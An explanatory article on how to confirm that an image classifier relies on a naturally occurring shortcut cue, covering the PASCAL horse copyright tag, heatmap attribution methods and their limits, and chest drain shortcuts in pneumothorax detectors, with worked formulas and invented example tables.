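# How to confirm that a model relies on a shortcut nobody planted

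## What has to be shown, and what is missing when the cue is natural

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "horse" or "boat". A training procedure adjusts the program until its scores fit the labels on a large collection of examples. Any regularity in those examples can improve the fit, even one unrelated to the task. For example, a program meant to find collapsed lungs on X-rays may respond to the drain that doctors insert to treat them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The drain is the cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer but isn't what the task is about. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists image backgrounds and watermarks among the cues in ordinary photographs, and hospital identifiers and scanner properties among those in medical images.

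Test results rarely expose a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and carry the same cue. Someone therefore has to suspect a particular cue and then show that the model's output depends on it.

### The horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a standard test in computer vision, is a collection of 9,963 photographs in which annotators marked twenty kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on it, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison with more tests. One classifier used an older technique called Fisher vectors. It summarises the edges in many small patches of a photograph, combines the summaries into one long list of numbers, and multiplies each number by a learned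 weight. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then tuned on PASCAL photographs.

The Fisher vector model and the network did about equally well on horses, with average precision scores of 80.45 and 81.60. Average precision is based on a ranking of all test images by their "horse" score, and it reaches 100 when every image with a horse ranks above every image without one. Over all twenty classes the network was well ahead, at 72.12 against 59.99, so the older Fisher vector model seemed to have kept up on horses.

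The researchers then made heatmaps, which score each part of an input by its supposed importance to the prediction. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output score backwards through the stages of the model until every pixel has a share. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted almost entirely the bottom-left corner of the photograph, where a small copyright tag named the source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the collection, they found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the images with horses. They report that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

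They also cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. For the reverse test, they put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly detected no horse, but it did detect one after they pasted the tag into the corner.

This is good evidence, but there is very little of it. Bach and colleagues edited one horse photograph and only predicted the resulting loss of accuracy. The later paper edits a handful of images. Estimating a rate would require making the same edit to every tagged horse photograph. This is manageable, since the training half of the collection has 287 images with horses, and the tagged fifth comes to fewer than sixty.

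The comparison with the network is also weaker than it looks, because the Fisher vector model learned from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the researchers tuned the network on the 2012 edition. The network's insensitivity to the tag may mean that it ignored a cue in its training data, or that the cue was rare or absent there. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to ImageNet, where the network had already trained on horse-like animals under labels such as "zebra" and "sorrel". They attribute the Fisher vector model's reliance on the tag to its layout, which keeps a separate block of numbers for each of eight areas: the whole photograph, three strips and four quarters. A tag that always sits in the same corner therefore gets a block largely to itself, and training can put weight there.

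### Four claims about the tag

"The model uses the tag" is a loose phrase. Someone who says it could mean any of these:

1. Tags are more common on horse photographs than on others.
2. The model can detect the tag.
3. The model relies on the tag.
4. The tag accounts for a certain share of the model's accuracy.

The claim about how common the tags are describes a cue-label association in the data. It can be settled without a model, by comparing the share of horse photographs that have a tag with the share of other photographs that do. Natural language inference provides another example. In this task, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* reports that a classifier that sees only the hypothesis clearly beats one that always picks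 the most common answer. The wording of the hypotheses must therefore contain cues to the label. This result doesn't show whether another model, which reads both sentences, uses those cues.

Detection happens inside the model. If the tag changes the model's internal numbers in a regular way, an investigator can train a small second classifier to tell from those numbers whether a tag is present. Success proves that the model holds information about the tag, but not that this information affects the output. A network trained on ImageNet quite possibly reacts somewhere to a line of printed text, yet this one's "horse" score hardly changed when the tag was removed.

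A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the input stays the same. The edited horse and car pictures are evidence about reliance, and most disputes about shortcuts are over whether a model relies on a cue in this sense.

Claiming that the tag accounts for some share of the model's accuracy is a further step, and people often take it without noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds 80 of 100 horses, including all 20 whose photographs carry a tag. If it still finds 5 of those 20 after an investigator removes the tags, the tag accounts for 15 of the 80 successes. If it still finds 18, the tag accounts for only 2, even if removing it lowered the score on every tagged photograph. The calculation should also include false alarms, since a tag on a picture of a car can make the model report a horse. For the real model, finding the share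 requires running the whole test again without the tags, because the 80.45 and the 20% are not enough to calculate it.

### Reliance as a difference between two outputs

Let $f(x)$ be the model's "horse" score for a picture $x$. Take $n$ pictures, each in a version with the cue and a version without it. Reliance is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{\text{with}}) - f(x_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

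The definition is incomplete unless it specifies the population of pictures. The tag may raise the score of a horse photograph a lot and that of a kitchen photograph only a little, because models of this kind do not simply add up separate contributions from separate parts of the picture. The spread of the differences also matters, not just their mean. If the cue raises the score on half the pictures and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, $\Delta$ is zero even though the model reacts to the cue every time.

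For the Fisher vector model one can write the difference out. Its score is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the long list of numbers describing the picture, $w$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Subtracting one version from the other removes the constant:

$$f(x^{\text{with}}) - f(x^{\text{without}}) = w \cdot \left[\phi(x^{\text{with}}) - \phi(x^{\text{without}})\right]$$

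The bracket corresponds to detection. If it is zero, the model does not distinguish the two pictures. The whole product corresponds to reliance, and it can be zero even when the bracket is large, if the weights on the affected numbers are zero or the weighted changes cancel out.

The same formula shows why a heatmap doesn't measure reliance. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the score of one picture, but measuring reliance requires comparing the scores of two, one with the tag and one without. In the Fisher vector model, the heat on the tag may not match the fall in the score when the tag is erased, because the last step in computing $\phi(x)$ rescales the list to a fixed length. Erasing the tag therefore also changes the numbers that describe the horse.

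### Necessity and sufficiency

Investigators often check only whether the label changes. Removing the cue then tests necessity. If the label changes from "horse" to something else when the tag is removed, the tag was necessary for that label on that picture. Adding the cue tests sufficiency. If the label changes to "horse" when the tag is added, the tag was enough, given the rest of that picture.

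Neither result implies the other, as a toy model illustrates. The model adds 1 to a score for a horse's shape and 1 for a tag, then subtracts a fixed threshold. It outputs "horse" when the result is above zero.

| Picture | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 0.5, "horse" | 1.5, "horse" |
| Horse without tag | −0.5, no horse | 0.5, "horse" |
| Car with tag | −0.5, no horse | 0.5, "horse" |
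| Car without tag | −1.5, no horse | −0.5, no horse |

With the high threshold, the model needs both the shape and the tag to label a photograph "horse". Removing the tag from a horse photograph changes the label, but adding it to a car photograph does not, so the tag is necessary but not sufficient. With the low threshold, either the shape or the tag is enough, so adding the tag to a car photograph changes the label, but removing it from a horse photograph does not. The tag adds exactly 1 point to the score in every row of both columns, so reliance, as the formula defines it, is the same in the two models. Someone who ran only one of the label tests would have missed that reliance in one of the models, which is a good reason to record the scores.

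The real Fisher vector model passed both tests, though on different pictures. The tag is still not necessary for "horse" in general, because four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, and a model that could not recognise any of those would have had an average precision far below 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps for the class by similarity and found four groups. In two of them the heat lay on the tag, one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones. In another it lay on the horse and rider, and in the last on wooden hurdles and other show-ring furniture. If a photograph has both a tag and a hurdle, the hurdle might well be enough to produce "horse" after the tag is removed, and a removal test that checked only the label would miss the tag's effect. In the car picture, the car stood on grass, as horses tend to. Grass alone did not produce "horse", since the untagged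 version was not labelled that way, but it may have added to the tag's effect. A picture of a tagged car in a garage would test the tag without the grass.

The "Clever Hans" of the 2019 paper's title was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes how he found out what the horse was responding to. He showed it numbers on cards, and it answered correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when he did not. In tests with large blinders, it was right 89% of the time when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Pfungst then gave the suspected signal on purpose. When he lowered his head, the horse started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. In 26 other trials, it kept tapping until he straightened up, whatever number he had asked for.

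### The missing photograph

Pfungst could ask the horse the same question with and without the signal, because the signal came from a person standing in the yard. The PASCAL tags were already in the photographs, so the dataset had no untagged copies of the same photographs for comparison.

The formula cannot be computed because one of its inputs is missing. For a tagged horse photograph, it requires the same picture as it looked before the tag was added. The photographer may still have that file, but the dataset does not include it. In medicine, the missing piece is a response, because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so one of the two outcomes stays unknown. With a classifier, by contrast, anyone with access to $f$ can run it on any picture they have, as many times as they like, and read off the score.

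An experimenter who plants a cue might start with clean photographs, stamp a tag on a fifth of the horse pictures, train a model on the result and keep the originals. Each stamped picture differs from its original only in the tag's pixels, so she can compute $\Delta$ by subtraction. She can also train a second model on the clean set to see what the first would have been like without the tags. With a natural cue, which entered the data through ordinary collection, the experimenter has neither cue-free originals nor a clean training set.

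Other real photographs are a poor replacement. In the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for boats, most of the heat lay on the water below the hull. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the model on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The picture counted strongly against "boat", and the model predicted "aeroplane". In the network, the outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat". These results are consistent with the Fisher vector model relying on water. But the ship was also a wreck, and the landscape was different from that in an ordinary boat photograph. Either difference could also have lowered the score.

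Editing comes closer, but something has to replace the cue, and the model may react to the replacement. Careful investigators therefore also make control edits, changes of the same kind and size that leave the cue alone. A copyright tag is an easy case because it is small, sits in a corner and has nothing of interest behind it. Water under a boat is much harder to remove, because the boat needs a new surface to rest on and the edited picture then shows a boat aground.

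For some cues that nobody planted, investigators can still make a matching input without the cue. The network in the horse study accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. On pictures of aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue bands of sky, which the network had come to use as a sign of "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this shortcut when they went through the heatmaps by eye. Because their own software added the bands, they could fill out the same photograph in another way and run the network again, and they report a strong effect on its output. This comparison is possible when the cue enters at a stage the investigator controls. The copyright tag, unlike the padding, was already in the photographs when the researchers received them.

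Adding a natural cue is easier than removing one because the picture without the cue already exists. When an experimenter pastes the tag onto a car picture, the two versions differ only in the pasted pixels, so the pair is as exact as any made with a planted cue. But this pair only shows the tag's effect on car pictures. Measuring its effect on horse photographs, where the tag actually occurs, requires a version without the tag, which somebody has to make up.

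## Turning a heatmap into a testable hypothesis

Researchers have to think of a natural cue before they can test whether a model relies on it. Heatmaps are the usual source of such ideas and a good one, but they are much worse at showing whether an idea is right, which researchers often use them for too.

### From one picture to a heatmap

Attribution methods, which produce heatmaps, differ in how they score a pixel. The simplest use the gradient, which is how fast the model's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients starts from a reference picture, usually plain black, and fades in the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way, then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's values in the real and reference pictures.

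Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the horse heatmaps, follows a fixed rule at each layer. If a unit $j$ in one layer of the network has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ in the layer below receives a share in proportion to $z_{ij}$, its contribution to unit $j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

In the basic version nothing gets lost on the way down, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

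Other attribution methods, like relevance propagation, can highlight regions that the model may not rely on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

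Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort heatmaps into groups, because nobody can study thousands of them closely. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and shrinks each one to a 20-by-20 grid. It then links each map to the few maps most like it. A matrix $W$ records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and a second matrix $D$ records how many links each map has.

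The eigenvalues of $L = D - W$ show how many groups there are. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. A person then works out what the maps in each group have in common.

This is how the researchers found that their network used the padding that made oblong aeroplane photographs square. The photographs show planes either in a clear blue sky or on the ground at airports. The heatmaps included a further small group, all from blue-sky photographs, with heat along the padded edges at the top and bottom.

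Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network treats a border without structure as a sign of an aeroplane. They made the photographs square in five other ways and compared the "aeroplane" scores. On average, every alternative lowered the score of the aeroplane photographs. Random noise, the busiest border, lowered it most. A plain band of random colour lowered it less, and a plain band of sky blue less still. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score. They raised it more on the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, where the bands go at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 portrait ones, where they go at the sides.

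Noise is a strange border for any photograph, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with aeroplanes. But a general sensitivity to strange borders would not obviously explain why sky blue did less harm than other plain colours, or why bands mattered more at the top and bottom. Even so, most of the heat in these photographs was on the aeroplanes, and the researchers conclude that the network did not mainly depend on the border.

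*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by ranking classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, used it to sort pictures by whether they contained a cue, in datasets where very few pictures broke the cue-label association, and report that it worked poorly with complex features and with such severe imbalance. SpRAy may also find no common pattern when a cue's position varies between pictures, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell.

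### Heat without a shortcut

The padding experiment provides the evidence that the network used the border. The heatmaps only suggested where to look. Many audits include no such experiment and conclude that the model uses a cue because the heatmap highlights it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference with planted watermarks.

They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, a pale translucent logo covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced set, the logo was on half the pictures of each animal, so it gave no information about which animal was shown. The third set had no logos. They trained 25 networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the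 average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark predicted the animal and fell to 0.79 when it no longer did. The balanced networks did equally well in every condition.

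If heat tracks what a network has learned, the confounded networks should put far more of it on the watermark than the others. Clark and colleagues made a watermarked and an unwatermarked copy of every test photograph and applied five attribution methods, including two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each heatmap they computed the relative importance of the watermark's area, ignoring whether the heat counted for or against a class:

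$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average heat per pixel in the watermark's area}}{\text{average heat per pixel in the whole picture}}$$

The ratio was around 1 on pictures without a watermark and around 2 on pictures with one, whatever the training data. Whether a picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained 2% or 3%. All five methods put slightly more heat on the watermark in networks trained on confounded data, but the difference is far too small to diagnose a single model.

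The 3% figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks. With those included, the training data explained 8% to 31% of the variation, but this doesn't support the method, because the heatmaps for those networks highlighted the watermark most strongly. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also produced similar maps.

This is partly because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel gets no heat, while a bright one can get a lot. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low numbers. Networks trained on the reversed pictures classified about as well as before. Yet Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and one variant of relevance propagation gave the watermark's area less heat when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients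 did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. The remaining two methods still highlighted the watermark.

A heatmap is about as likely to highlight a watermark when the model doesn't rely on the shortcut as when it does, so seeing a highlighted watermark should barely change an auditor's opinion. The absence of highlighting isn't reassuring either. In the confounded set, a missing watermark was as good a sign of a cat as a watermark was of a dog, but the heatmaps showed no unusual heat in that area on unwatermarked pictures.

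### The case for heatmaps

The heatmaps in this experiment may still have been accurate. Clark and colleagues grouped their networks by what the watermark revealed about the label during training, but a network relies on a cue if changing the cue changes its output. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded pictures, so the watermark probably altered their scores just by being a strange object in the way. Clark and colleagues also point out that a network trained on the balanced set might use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the fur underneath. In both cases, the heat could reflect a real effect on the output without any shortcut.

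An earlier experiment partly closes this loophole. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, with a text tag, a stripe pattern or a background blur planted on a single class. To measure each model's reliance on the cue directly, they added it to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time.

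They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and unrelated pictures score close to 0. For the tag on dog photographs, the plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the spurious models and 0.76 for the normal ones. The maps therefore pointed to the tag at least as clearly for models that almost never changed their answer because of it as for models that nearly always did. On the hand X-rays, the spurious models scored higher, as expected, but the difference was small (0.65 against 0.56). The cue may still have slightly changed the normal models' output scores, since the check only counted switched predictions.

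Adebayo and colleagues were mainly concerned with the auditor who doesn't know what to look for and has only pictures without the cue. On such pictures, most methods produced maps for the spurious and normal models that had a similarity of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers class as weak. But an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and the difference between two maps of an untagged hand would not lead anyone to think of a tag. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

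Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. When the model relied on a planted cue, people who saw heatmaps gave a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. People who saw no explanation gave a median of 4. The only group that clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that scores user-chosen concepts instead of pixels. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists similar objections from critics of explanations in medicine, including a finding that explanations sometimes make users more inclined to accept a machine's answer uncritically.

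A better argument for heatmaps is that Clark and colleagues' test was limited. They ignored the sign of the heat, so they couldn't distinguish a watermark that consistently counts towards "dog" from one that counts in no consistent direction. A signed comparison might separate the networks better. They also tested only one type of network and used each method's default settings, though they reply that nobody could tune a method in a real audit, where the right answers are unknown.

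Some tests have also turned out well. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained with a small white square in the top-left corner of every automobile picture and no cat picture. On test pictures without the square, the hottest point of Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse maps from the network's later layers, still fell on that corner 92% of the time. The corner was empty, so salience can't explain this. But the square was a perfect predictor, which natural cues seldom are, and the hottest point of a plain gradient map fell there just 56% of the time. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a planted shortcut in steps from 0% to 100% and measured how much importance its method gave to real concepts. These scores followed the model's shift to the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three variants of a rival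 method tracked the shift reliably on both datasets. This result is encouraging, but it covers one new method, which scores concepts, and it comes from that method's inventors.

Since 2022, researchers have largely looked for methods that don't require the auditor to spot the cue. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that adds up the heat on meaningful regions across many pictures. It detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of them. For sound recordings, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, cut out the segments that seem to explain a decision, have language models describe them, and give people a list of recurring concepts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a more ambitious method, which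 trains a second model to detect the suspected cue and compares its heatmaps with those of the audited model. The heatmaps could still overlap because of salience, since a bright object may attract heat in both. These methods are good ways to find candidate shortcuts, but each candidate still needs a test.

### Writing the hypothesis down

Suppose a heatmap for a model that detects collapsed lungs highlights the area around a chest drain. The auditor should first describe the cue so that someone who has never seen the heatmap could find it in an X-ray. "A chest drain is visible anywhere on the X-ray" is specific enough, but "the model looks at the side of the chest" is too vague.

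The description should also mention features that tend to appear with the cue. In the horse photographs, the network seemed to do better on pictures with a hurdle. But those pictures mostly show horses head-on in mid-jump, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from the heatmaps that the network was responding to the horse and the rider's knees. That evidence seems weak compared with the watermark experiment. Patients with a chest drain often have other tubes and lie in bed for the X-ray, so the auditor should record those features as well.

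Next, people label which pictures contain the cue, without seeing the heatmaps or the model's predictions. If they used the heatmaps, they would miss every drain that the heatmaps did not highlight, and the labels would agree with the heatmaps by construction. It helps to have two people label the same sample, because frequent disagreement means the description is too vague. Delzer and Bender note that labelling by hand is often infeasible. SpRAy groups can be used instead, but they come from heatmaps, so they aren't an independent check.

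The labels then go into a table of cue against class, for the training and test data separately. These numbers are invented:

| Data | Class | Drain | No drain | Share with drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Collapsed lung | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Training | No collapsed lung | 180 | 8,820 | 2% |
| Test | Collapsed lung | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Test | No collapsed lung | 36 | 1,764 | 2% |

The training rows show an association that the model could have learned. The test rows have the same association, so using drains would help a model score well on the test set. Only 36 test pictures have a drain and no collapsed lung, which limits the precision of any later comparison of error rates with and without drains. *UNMASK* (2026), a procedure for text classifiers, uses this kind of case to screen candidate cues. Among texts where the associated label is wrong, it checks whether the classifier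 predicts that label more often when the cue is present. If not, it drops the cue before moving on to edited texts.

For the cat and dog networks, this table would have shown differences between the training sets that the heatmaps could not. The shares are 80% and 20% in the confounded set, 50% and 50% in the balanced set, and zero in the last. Equal shares are a strong reason to doubt that the model learned the cue as a shortcut from those data, although a model trained on another collection first may have learned the association there. Unequal shares show only that the shortcut was available.

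Finally, the auditor writes down what each later test should show if the model relies on drains, and what would count against it:

| Test | Expected if the model relies on drains | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare real X-rays | Among patients without a collapsed lung, scores are higher with a drain | Similar scores, from enough pictures to detect a difference |
| Test at another hospital | Accuracy falls where drains no longer go with collapsed lungs | Accuracy holds there |
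| Remove the drain | The score falls more than after an equally large edit elsewhere | The fall is no larger than for the control edit |
| Add a drain to an X-ray without a collapsed lung | The score rises more than after adding another kind of tube | No extra rise |
| Edit the drain out with a generative model | The score falls although the lung looks the same | The score stays put |

The auditor also needs to set thresholds in advance, such as how much further the score must fall than it does in the control. Otherwise almost any change in the score can pass as confirmation. She should also set a minimum number of X-rays below which a result counts as inconclusive, since finding no difference among 36 X-rays may only mean that 36 was too few. She should exclude the X-rays whose heatmaps suggested the drain from the tests, because they are the most likely to fit the hypothesis by chance.

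If she goes back to heatmaps at this stage, she can follow Adebayo and colleagues' advice to use pictures that contain the suspected cue and compute the heatmap for the class associated with it. It also helps to run the same pictures through a model believed not to use drains. If that model's heatmap highlights the drain too, the original heatmap is not evidence of a shortcut.

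## Comparing real inputs with and without the cue

The easiest test in the auditor's table needs no editing and no new images. She runs the model on the X-rays she has labelled for drains and compares its behaviour on those with a drain and those without. This stratified comparison can expose a serious fault, but it is weak evidence that the model relies on the drain, because the two sets of X-rays come from different patients and the drain is seldom the only difference between them.

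### Four cells

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Splitting each class by the cue gives four cells: pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without a drain, a drain but no pneumothorax, and neither. Sorting the images is the most laborious step. *Detection of missed pneumothorax on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of any method for recognising drains as a limitation of earlier detectors, and in most of the studies below people labelled the drains by eye. Text is easier to sort, and *UNMASK* writes each candidate cue as a true-or-false rule that a program can check on every input.

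In the two pneumothorax cells, the auditor reports sensitivity, the share of cases that the model detects. In the other two, she reports the false-positive rate, the share of patients without a pneumothorax whom the model flags as having one. She uses the same score threshold in all four cells and gives each rate an interval. In the invented test set from the last section, 36 X-rays had a drain and no pneumothorax, and 1,764 had neither. Suppose the model produces 9 false positives among the 36 and 88 among the 1,764. The rates are 25% and 5%, with 95% intervals of about 14% to 41% and 4% to 6%, so 36 X-rays are enough to reveal a difference this large. With 3 false positives among the 36, the interval would run from 3% to 22%, which is consistent with either no difference or a fourfold increase. These intervals treat every X-ray as independent, but collections often hold several X-rays of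 one patient, so the auditor should keep one per patient or calculate the intervals by resampling patients.

An AUROC (AUC in most medical papers) compares scores from one cell with the condition and one without it, so four cells give four AUROCs. The result depends heavily on which cells are paired. Suppose a model's scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1, and a pneumothorax and a drain each add 1 to the score.

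| | Against no pneumothorax, drain | Against no pneumothorax, no drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.50 | 0.76 |

An auditor who compared the AUROC for patients with and without drains would get 0.76 in both groups and conclude that drains made no difference. The model adds the same amount to the score of every patient with a drain, which doesn't change the ranking within either group. The effect appears when positive cases from one group are ranked against negative cases from the other. The model looks excellent when the positive cases have the drains, but does no better than guessing when the negative cases have them.

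The most informative X-rays are those with the cue, a chest drain, but without the class, pneumothorax. When a patient has both, either could explain a high score, and an unusually large pneumothorax could explain an unusually high one. When a patient has only the drain, the severity of a pneumothorax can't explain a high score. If false alarms are much more common in this group than among patients with neither, the model is responding to the drain or to something that comes with it.

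This cell is often small, and its labels can be unreliable. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, warn that some drained patients whom radiologists label as free of pneumothorax still have a little air in the chest that the X-ray doesn't show. They doubt that an algorithm could detect it either, but if one did, its correct answer would count as a false alarm.

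### The chest drain studies

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for fourteen conditions. CheXNet, a neural network trained on it, became a standard point of comparison. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a reproduction of CheXNet. Many of the pneumothoraces the reproduction missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set for drains and found one on 80% of them. The reproduction's AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

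These numbers aren't quite consistent. If both groups of cases were compared with the same X-rays without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted 80 to 20, which is 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would fit if closer to 60% of the cases had drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports drains on 49.5% of the men's pneumothorax X-rays and 42.8% of the women's, using other people's labels for a different sample of the collection, and notes the disagreement between studies. The gap of 17 points is large enough that some mislabelling wouldn't eliminate it, but its exact size is uncertain.

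Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with new models. They trained on CheXpert, another public collection, and tested on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled the CheXpert drains and discarded images on which they could not agree. Each test set contained 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain varied. These are the average AUROCs for the models with the most training data, 24,000 X-rays:

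| Pneumothorax cases with a drain | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The order was the same for every amount of training data they tried. *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, an earlier abstract from the group (Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues), reports the same pattern with higher scores (0.96 with drains, 0.89 without). It also describes a breast cancer model whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 when the researchers left out mammograms with text on them.

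Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that networks memorise drains as a shortcut, but their design can't establish that. X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax would have been the most informative, and none of the 300 X-rays without a pneumothorax had a drain. The table shows that the models rank drained cases higher than undrained ones, which would also happen if the drained ones were easier to recognise.

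Olesen and colleagues had CheXpert X-rays for that cell. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax and compared its confidence across the four cells, for men and women separately. The network's confidence was consistently higher when the patient had a drain, including among patients without a pneumothorax. This is better evidence than a difference in sensitivity, although patients with a drain may also differ from those without one in other ways.

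They found a similar pattern for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. This time they suspected that the model relied on heart monitor cables. They sorted X-rays into clusters and checked 100 from the cluster where the model did best and 100 from the one where it did worst. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared on 95% of the X-rays in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, cables appeared on 50% in the worst and 99% in the best. The model therefore did worst where cables were more common in patients without atelectasis than in patients with it.

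### Drains mark treated patients

Doctors insert a drain when a pneumothorax is big or dangerous enough to need one. Patients with drains therefore differ from the rest in how severe their condition is, what caused it and what other care they are receiving. The average score of drained cases minus that of undrained cases mixes these differences with any effect of the drain. In the notation used earlier for reliance:

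$$E[f(x)\mid\text{drain}]-E[f(x)\mid\text{no drain}]=R+B$$

$$R=E[f(x^{\text{with}})-f(x^{\text{without}})\mid\text{drain}]$$

$$B=E[f(x^{\text{without}})\mid\text{drain}]-E[f(x)\mid\text{no drain}]$$

$R$ is the model's reliance on drains, averaged over the X-rays that have one. $B$ is how much the model's scores for those X-rays would have differed from its scores for the other X-rays had the drains not been there. Both depend on the missing picture $x^{\text{without}}$, so the auditor can measure their sum but not either one separately.

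An invented example shows how large $B$ can be. Suppose a model uses only the size of the pneumothorax. It detects 95% of large ones and 60% of small ones, and a drain makes no difference to its output. Large pneumothoraces make up 90% of cases with a drain and 30% of cases without one.

| | Large | Small | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 90% of cases | 10% of cases | 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5% |
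| Without a drain | 30% of cases | 70% of cases | 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5% |

The gap is 21 points even though the model doesn't rely on drains at all. It equals the difference in detection between large and small pneumothoraces (35 points) multiplied by the difference in how common large ones are between drained and undrained cases (60 points). The same calculation gives a rough check on any rival explanation that involves a single yes-or-no feature. Size could account for the whole 17-point gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported if, say, it changed the AUROC by 0.34 and large pneumothoraces were 50 percentage points more common among drained cases. Both differences would be large, but not absurdly so.

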